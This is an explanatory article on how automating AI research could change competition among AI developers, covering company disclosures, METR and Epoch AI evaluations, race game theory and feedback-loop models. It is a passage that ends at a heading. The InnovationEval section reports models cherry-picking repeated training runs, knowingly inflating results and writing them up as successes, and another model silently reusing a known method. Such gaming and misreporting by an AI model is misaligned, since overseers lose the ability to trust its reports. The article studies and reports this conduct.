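# How automating AI research and engineering would change competition among firms and researchers

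## What does it mean to automate AI research, and why would it affect competition?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. It matters most to frontier developers, the firms that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These firms are openly pursuing it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". Anthropic's model Claude already leads 26% of the company's research and development, always under human supervision, according to the Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026).

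Technology firms have always competed through the skill of their researchers and the quality of their tools. AI firms' products are now becoming tools for their own research. This could let a leader pull far ahead of its rivals, and could also leave competing firms unable to slow down even if they all fear the resulting speed.

### How a developer makes a better model

A large AI model is a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. Developers set those values by running the model over a huge body of data, on thousands of chips, and changing them in small steps to improve the model's answers. Because the final training run is expensive, developers first test their ideas in smaller experiments.

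In a hypothetical case, a researcher suspects that a model would get better at proofs if mathematics texts came late in its training instead of early. The researcher writes code for two small training runs that differ only in this respect, starts them, watches for crashes and compares the two models on a set of problems. The hard part is deciding whether the difference is real and whether it would hold in training runs a thousand times larger. Chan and colleagues sort such work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides it more coarsely into engineering, which covers the code, the infrastructure and the oversight of training, and research, which covers what to test, what the results mean and what to try next.

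*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) counts both people and experimental compute as inputs to AI research. Experimental compute is the computing power that a developer uses for research experiments rather than for final training runs or serving customers. A developer that uses its own models as research assistants also needs inference compute, the computing power to run a finished model. Developers use these inputs to raise algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Better algorithms, training compute and data then combine to make a more capable model.

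Better algorithms have made AI training much more efficient. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), gives a long-run rate of about three times a year and cites an estimate of six times a year for modern models. It attributes the gains largely to many small, accumulated changes, with breakthroughs playing a lesser part.

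Computing power limits how many such changes a firm can test. A team with a hundred promising ideas and enough chips for ten experiments cannot test the other ninety, and hiring more people will not help much. Economists call inputs complements when having more of one makes the other more valuable. When inputs depend strongly on each other, the scarcer one limits output. Genewein and colleagues point out that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to wait for larger and larger experiments to finish.

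Training data can also run short, because models are growing faster than the supply of new human text worth training on. Developers can have models generate data, but doing this repeatedly without care can make later models worse. Genewein and colleagues think careful selection of generated data, especially from conversations with millions of users, may get around the shortage. If so, having many customers would help a firm do research.

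### What AI systems can take over

AI researchers interviewed by David Owen of the research group Epoch AI for *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. They expected coding to be automated first, and it was. AI systems now also draw charts and look for patterns across experimental runs. Chan and colleagues are more cautious about the monitoring of large training runs, where engineers rely on rules of thumb and step in as problems arise, because there is little data on how well AI systems do it. AI systems can also do some of the ranking of ideas. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts.

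An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 shows most clearly how far this can go. Agents built on Claude, copies of the model that could run code and act over many steps, worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

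That leaves the choice of problem, which researchers call taste. Favaro and Clark give two reasons why it may be a weaker barrier than it looks. Most progress in AI is incremental, so a system that only executes well still speeds up most of the work, and taste may be another ability that models lack at first and later acquire. The second reason is harder to support because models have improved most on tasks where their answers can be checked. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that training on a model's own output works in mathematics and code, where a checker exists, but degrades elsewhere. No checker exists for whether a research question was worth asking, and it may take years to find out, after the money has been spent. Favaro and Clark also acknowledge that scaling up models might not produce the judgement of a great researcher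 at all.

"Automated" can therefore mean very different things. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the job into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. The ratings are subjective, as Epoch AI admits, but the scale gives a usable vocabulary:

- With **assistance**, a person drives the work and reviews everything, and AI makes parts of it faster.
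- With **automation of most tasks**, AI completes most of the work from a high-level request, while people choose the goals and approve the results.
- With **full automation**, no step needs a person.

The last two differ more than they seem to. Suppose a project takes a hundred days and AI reduces ninety of them to nothing. Ten days remain, so the project goes ten times faster, and further improvements in AI at the automated work can't speed it up more. If AI also automates nine of the remaining ten days, the project goes a hundred times faster than it did originally. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because human review became a new bottleneck once Claude was producing much more code.

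*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as a benefit equal to having the company's employees work five times faster. Research would not speed up as much, because experiments would still have to wait for chips. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that slow adoption or regulation could keep people employed in research even after machines match them on quality and cost.

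### From Good's argument to recursive self-improvement

The idea that machines might improve machines is much older than the systems that now do some of this work. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion".

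Good's premises establish that the machine could build a better successor, but not how much better or how soon, so they don't justify "unquestionably". If one generation improves on the last by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5% and so on, the series levels off about 21% above its starting point, even though each machine builds a better one. Cunningham and colleagues make the more general objection that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

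Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is credited with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s, and possibly with coining it. The phrase has never had one agreed meaning. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (ABC News, 2026) reports that some AI companies apply it to any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, and others only to a fully autonomous process. Under the broader definition, recursive self-improvement is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said in the same article that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Favaro and Clark use the stricter definition, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and say that nobody has achieved this.

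Neither reading covers the speed of AI progress, which is what most people worry about. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separately define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that keeps speeding up even when staff, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. They roughly calculate that the feedback from AI progress to further progress is still too weak for this, but is getting stronger. A laboratory could in principle automate everything and see no such acceleration because it had run out of useful experiments that its chips could support. Acceleration could also happen while people still did some of the work.

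Recursive self-improvement is most useful as a name for the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build better ones still. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), improvement can come from a whole research system of agents, people, automated tests and machines. The process need not involve a single program rewriting its own code.

### Why this differs from automating another job

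A frontier AI developer that automates part of its research can use the model it sells to help make the next one, and it may have the best version in use internally before anyone outside can buy it. A lead in today's product can therefore become faster progress on later ones. By contrast, a bank that automates its bookkeeping lowers its costs but does not get better at inventing bookkeeping software, and a rival can usually buy the same package. The difference is one of degree, since computers have long helped to design computers, but the feedback loop in AI research is unusually short and runs largely inside one company. Anthropic already appears to treat this sort of know-how as worth guarding. When METR, which evaluates AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment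 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's stated aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Whether a head start grows depends on how quickly rivals learn the same techniques.

### The game theory of a race

If faster progress now leads to faster progress later, each developer has to care about what the others are doing. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. A game consists of players, the strategies open to them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only its own.

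The table below comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In each round, two players choose between safe and unsafe development. Each cell shows player A's payoff first, then player B's.

| | B develops safely | B develops unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **A develops safely** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A develops unsafely** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

In the top-left cell, A can raise its payoff from 1 to 2.4 by switching to unsafe development, so that cell is not an equilibrium. In the bottom-right cell, a player who switches alone drops from 2 to 0.6, so neither switches and that cell is the equilibrium. Both players do better there than they would if both were safe, so a race does not necessarily leave them worse off.

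In the experiment, unsafe play also builds up a risk of disaster for the player who chooses it, and this risk creates the trap. Without it, the expected totals over the whole race are 68 for mutual unsafe play and 59 for mutual safe play. Multiplying 68 by the chance of escaping disaster gives less than 59 once the risk passes about 13%. Beyond that point, both players would be better off if they both played safe, but the unsafe choice still yields more in every round.

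A prisoner's dilemma has this conflict built into a single table. Each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. With invented payoffs for two developers:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Better information would not change this, because A would race even if it knew for certain that B would hold back.

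Now lower the reward for racing ahead of a restrained rival, perhaps because the winner would share in any accident, and raise the reward for mutual restraint. The result is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together or settle for a hare apiece. Each player prefers restraint if the other is restrained:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
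| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

This game has two equilibria in which each player makes a definite choice: both hold back, or both race. Which one they reach depends on trust. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *q*, A's expected payoff is 4*q* + (1 − *q*) from holding back and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) from racing. Holding back is better for A only when *q* exceeds one half, so two developers who both want restraint can still race because each doubts the other. In the simulations of *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), most pairings of players in a one-off stag hunt settled on the stag, but pairs of AI agents settled on the hare.

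None of these games is zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other side's loss, as when two firms divide a market of fixed size. An outcome is positive-sum when the players together end up with more than they otherwise would, so nobody has to lose if they can share the surplus. If the prisoner's dilemma payoffs are in billions of dollars, the players get $6 billion in total when both show restraint and $4 billion when both race. For a developer that cares only about coming first, however, the race would be zero-sum, because there is only one first place and no agreement can create another.

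Researchers disagree about whether AI competition is better described as a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, models capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts that the political scientist Robert Jervis had the same difficulty with arms races between states and analysed them both ways. Favaro and Clark's essay describes both games. They expect that Anthropic would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, which is how a player in a stag hunt would act. They also call the incentive to defect quietly "enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Developers mainly need reliable evidence about one another if they are in a stag hunt, but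 in a prisoner's dilemma they also need something that makes the losses from defecting exceed the gains.

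## How much of AI research is automated now?

How far these races apply today depends on how much AI research is already automated, and most of what outsiders know about that comes from the developers themselves. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the evidence as "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". The companies have released a good deal more since then, but *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, still described an October report on their efforts to build self-improving AI as "a rare look".

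### What Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed

The figures for how much AI research is automated measure very different things. Most of Anthropic's come from its June essay. In mid-September the company added that Claude "leads" 26% of research and development, a term that Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains. On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn.

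| Figure | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much code per engineer | Second quarter of 2026, against 2024 | Lines of code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic |
| More than 80% of code written by Claude | May 2026 | Share of merged lines that the company can attribute to Claude | Anthropic |
| 4 times as much output | March 2026 | Median estimate by 130 research staff of their output with the model Mythos Preview, against no AI at all | Anthropic |
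| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Mid-August 2026 | Running time of coding agents, in eight-hour days | OpenAI |
| Automated research intern | September 2026 | A system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | OpenAI |
| Claude leads 26% of research and development | September 2026 | Work in which Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision | Fortune |

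Anthropic's essay gives two baselines for its eightfold increase in merged code (code accepted into the company's shared codebase), 2021 to 2025 in its opening and 2024 in the detailed account. The 2024 baseline is better because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and had already begun to rise in 2025.

On Epoch AI's scale, work that Claude "leads" roughly corresponds to automation of most tasks, with a person still supervising. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that work instantly, the work as a whole would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. The real speedup could be larger, because Claude also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

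OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 measures how long agents run. An agent that spends six hours chasing a bug of its own making adds as much to the total as one that spends six hours fixing a real one, and a researcher can run several at once. The ratio does show heavy use, and how recent it is: before June 2026, agents across the research organisation ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, which is the size of a salary. ("Researcher" is a loose word here. OpenAI applies it to everyone in its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.)

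The qualifiers "well-defined" and "under human direction" are very important in the definition of a research intern. In the preceding six months, over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention, and those tasks are shorter than the "few days" in the definition. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

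OpenAI also announced in July that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller one, Luna. Post-training is the later stage of training, which turns a raw model into a useful assistant. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Sol did this autonomously from "a fairly underspecified prompt". Post-training a smaller model is much easier than designing a better successor. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report OpenAI's statement that Sol saved its researchers several weeks. They add that the 81-page system card, which describes OpenAI's tests of the model, does not mention the episode.

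### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic acknowledges that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A researcher who needs 5,000 lines of code to find out that an idea is bad has made no more progress than one who finds out with 50, and somebody has to check, run and maintain every line.

People also ask for different code when it takes less effort to produce. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but they did not save the company four years of work, because no one was going to spend four years on them. Code that people ask for only once it takes almost no effort to produce is usually worth less, per line,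 than the code they were already writing.

Once the code is right, a researcher still has to run the experiment. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter rose alongside the use of its coding agents and reached a record in August 2026. Its supply of chips also grew a lot over the same period, so the company can't say how much of the increase came from the agents.

Asking researchers how much more they get done with AI avoids the problem of counting lines of code, but people are poor judges of their own productivity gains. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than the fourfold median in its poll, partly because METR has found that software developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

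Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, which measured how fast the company's models were improving. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They mainly measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

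The estimate depends heavily on the method. Other analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. METR says the lower number may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. If so, AI raised the pace from 1 to about 1.7, and other causes added the remaining 0.2.

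Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, its researchers felt four times as productive, and its models improved about twice as fast. These figures cover different periods and use different baselines, so the exact halving from one to the next may not mean much. But the gains should be smaller when the measure is closer to research results than to code output, because research includes work that AI does less well and experiments that have to wait for chips.

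Anthropic's own public estimate was lower still. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly described the speedup from AI as significant but short of a doubling. In a private version of the same document, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public wording was accurate but incomplete, because it didn't show how close to two the company thought the speedup was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

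### Tests of whole research projects

All of these figures describe people and AI working together. To see what AI could do alone, Epoch AI built a test called InnovationEval, which Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe. They took a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper on it. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access, and had to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. The result was the share of SDPO's improvement that the model's own technique achieved:

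(score of the model's technique − baseline score) / (score of SDPO − baseline score)

On a generous reading, Sol's technique reached 35%, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar running times and left out gains that broke the spirit of the task, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve on the baseline.

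Both models then wrote up their work as a success. Two training runs of the same method give slightly different scores by chance, so anyone who repeats a run often enough and reports the best score will appear to have improved something. Both models did this, and the records of their reasoning show they had recognised it would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Such reporting also makes automation less useful, because a firm that has to check every result by hand loses much of the time it hoped to save.

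Newer models came out before Epoch AI had finished the test, and they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper. This last result suggests that the models lack not only ideas but also the skill to make a known method work.

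One technique is a very small sample. The comparison is also hard on the models, because Epoch AI chose SDPO knowing it had worked, and most ideas that human researchers try fail. A fairer comparison would be with a human team given the same 3,000 GPU-hours and no hint. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", but add that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

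Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research questions without setting a numerical target. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent. The papers' human authors then graded the agent's work as they would any other submission, a method Kirgis and colleagues call shadow evaluation. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble what a model for tables of data was built to handle. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credits for GPUs and full access to the web.

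The authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, twelve of the collaborators had estimated the chance of a "weak accept" or better, and their median estimate was 30%, so the rejections were not very surprising. The engineering was more surprising, because nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except a bug in the software that ran the agents.

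Both agents lacked judgement about when a question had been answered. They started from hypotheses much like the human authors' own, but discarded them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Each finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. In about fifteen rounds of self-review, an AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of running the different experiment they needed.

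Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had faked or hidden results, unlike the models in Epoch AI's test. Their reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers, which may have made them harsher. Two papers are also too few to represent all of AI research. To test whether a weak model or poor supporting software explained the result, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all of the same failures. They plan further runs with Opus 5 and Fable 5.

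More basically, it is unclear what the rejections mean for frontier developers, because no outsider knows how much of these firms' progress depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily improving a known score, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. If progress comes mostly from improving known scores, as Anthropic's essay argues, a developer could automate a large part of it with agents that would never get a paper into NeurIPS.

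A clear score is not always enough for agents to do well. Anthropic's safety experiment in April and Epoch AI's test both had one, but agents closed 97% of a performance gap in the first, while models made almost no progress in the second. The second test set a higher bar, SDPO, which was a finished and successful piece of research, whereas Anthropic's agents had to beat what two people had managed in about a week. Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw results between these two when it set many models to work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's values during training. It found that the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them and how they read noisy results. The best runs made progress, but every technique behind that progress resembled something already in the literature. For now, agents with a clear score seem to be good at finding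 and combining known ideas, but there is little evidence that they can come up with important new ones.

### What AI does well, and how quickly that has changed

OpenAI used Epoch AI's list of research tasks to categorise the output of its researchers' coding agents. The list runs from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing experiments, to communicating the results. In January 2026 most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and the monitoring of runs. Several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal share of the output. These measures show how much the agents were used, but not how well they did each job.

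AI is strongest where the goal is fixed and each attempt gets a quick score. Anthropic tests every new Claude model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a real training speedup, because it depends on how inefficient the original program was. Comparing models with each other and with people on this test is still fair.

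Claude's debugging has improved nearly as fast. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude little more than access to the machines and some text about the problem. Claude traced the crashes to one obscure setting in about two hours, a task that would have taken a person two or three days. On the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff give it, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged whether each attempt succeeded, so the increase is more reliable than the success rates themselves.

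It is less clear how well models choose what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for a next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, some months later, won 64%. These moments were selected because the person had chosen badly, which made the person easier to beat. On 127 other moments where the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. A researcher could use such a model for a second opinion when stuck, but would do worse by always following its suggestions.

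Epoch AI has also tested the models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In October the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average by the standards Epoch AI applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, six models, including the successors to those two, took the same kind of test, and none met the standard for an employee. Epoch AI does not train frontier models, so these results are better evidence about research work in general than about work at a developer.

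The pace of change is easiest to see in the length of the tasks that models can finish. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a person, and records the length at which a model succeeds half the time. That was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. According to Anthropic, this length used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four. Mythos Preview reached at least sixteen hours, close to the longest that METR could measure. Some other tests that used to distinguish between models no longer do so. On CORE-Bench, where a model has to reproduce a published study from its code and data, success rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum in fifteen months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities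 are improving rapidly*, warned in November that such abilities are getting harder to measure.

Most of the researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 expected AI research to speed up significantly once models could solve the engineering tests then in use. Automation has since advanced faster in coding than in almost any other part of the job. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. People still make most of the decisions about which experiments are worth running.

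## When would AI-assisted research keep speeding itself up?

AI can make research faster without making it keep accelerating. If a new AI model lets researchers do four times as much work and later models add nothing more, progress speeds up once, then holds steady or slows as good ideas run out. Progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement in AI helps research enough to bring the next improvement sooner. Figures for code and productivity aren't enough to tell which is happening, because they don't measure how much harder the next improvement will be to find. Cunningham and colleagues built a model that accounts for both the productivity gains and the difficulty of finding further improvements.

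### Ideas get harder to find

They started from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives its central equation as:

rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, which for AI means algorithmic efficiency. L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 because some researchers duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number may not double what they achieve. β is greater than zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

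Suppose β is 0.6 and the number of researchers stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the rate of improvement rises by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.32, but the same percentage gain now requires twice as much improvement. The growth rate therefore falls to about 66% of what it was. To keep growth steady, the developer would need about 52% more researchers each time efficiency doubled, even if none of them duplicated work.

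The exponent of 0.4 is the self-feedback elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of improvement when efficiency rises by 1%. With a fixed staff, growth speeds up only if this elasticity is above 1. Economists have found it to be well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Those industries have kept improving because firms and governments kept adding researchers.

### Adding AI to the research team

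Cunningham and colleagues then assume that AI does some of the research. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, and the more capable model helps find better algorithms. They call this the core feedback loop.

Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency makes models 0.5% more capable, and a 1% rise in capability makes research find improvements 0.8% faster. The effect of the loop is the product of the two, 0.4%. The self-feedback effect happens at the same time, so it has to be added. Progress accelerates without extra staff or chips if:

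self-feedback + (response of research to capability × response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The table compares three cases with invented numbers. In each, the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| | No help from AI | Weaker loop | Stronger loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-feedback | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Response of research to capability | 0 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Response of capability to efficiency | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
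| Total | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 52% longer | 15% longer | 7% shorter |
| Time for ten doublings | 61 years | 10 years | Under 4 years |

Researchers in this field say the weaker loop "fizzles" because each doubling takes longer than the one before. It still brings a thousandfold improvement in ten years instead of sixty-one. A firm with such a loop would have an enormous advantage over rivals without one, even though its progress was not accelerating.

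If the stronger loop continued forever, efficiency would become infinite after about seven and a half years. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen. Efficiency cannot become infinite, so some elasticity must fall before then, making the model inaccurate. The model also treats AI development as one effort, whereas models of several linked developers have to account for what the developers learn from one another.

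### How close is AI research to the threshold?

To estimate whether the loop is already strong enough, Cunningham and colleagues combined staff, experimental compute and inference compute into a single quantity, research effort. They could then rewrite the condition in terms of things that somebody has at least tried to measure:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

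The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it already accounts for ideas getting harder to find. They took both efficiency and effort to triple every year, which gives a return of 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which models gain about 6.5 points each time training compute rises 2.7-fold, and assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. For research to keep speeding itself up, the response of research effort to capability then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

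A one-point gain on the index would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so under this model Anthropic would cross the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15%.

The actual gain seems to be about 9% for each point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster, but Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which is equivalent to about 9% compounded over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.

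Neither number is very reliable. The 15% depends on how fast algorithms are improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list estimates that differ widely. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as the highest estimate suggests, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7% and AI research has already passed it. If efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18%. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. No developer publishes how it divides its research budget between people, experiments and running AI researchers, so outsiders can't correct for this.

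The 9% figure relies on Anthropic's staff poll, which was about Mythos Preview, but the 16 points measure the distance to Opus 4.8. If the true gain was only twofold, the figure drops to about 4%. The poll also covers only the staff's own work, so total research effort would have risen by less.

All of these corrections make the loop look weaker. But 9% a point is an average over more than a year, and the loop's strength now depends on the gain from the newest models. The fourfold rise in productivity could consist of a 1.3-fold rise over the first eight points and a 3.1-fold rise over the last eight. The rate would then be only 3% a point in the first half and 14% in the second, which is just under the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, as one would expect given how little the early coding assistants helped.

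They also describe a way to estimate the response of research effort from what firms spend. If a developer divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much those researchers contribute. Multiplying that share by a factor for how much a better model is worth, relative to running more copies, gives the response. Studies from 2023, before coding agents, imply a factor between 0.15 and 0.3, though it may well be higher now. Even at 0.3, a developer would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 it could not reach the threshold at all. Still, a firm's accountants could calculate the budget share, and it would be more informative than another poll of the firm's engineers.

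Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI research is below the threshold and probably approaching it. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, which gives the conclusion weight. But they cite Cunningham and colleagues for it, so it isn't a second measurement.

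### Could better software be enough?

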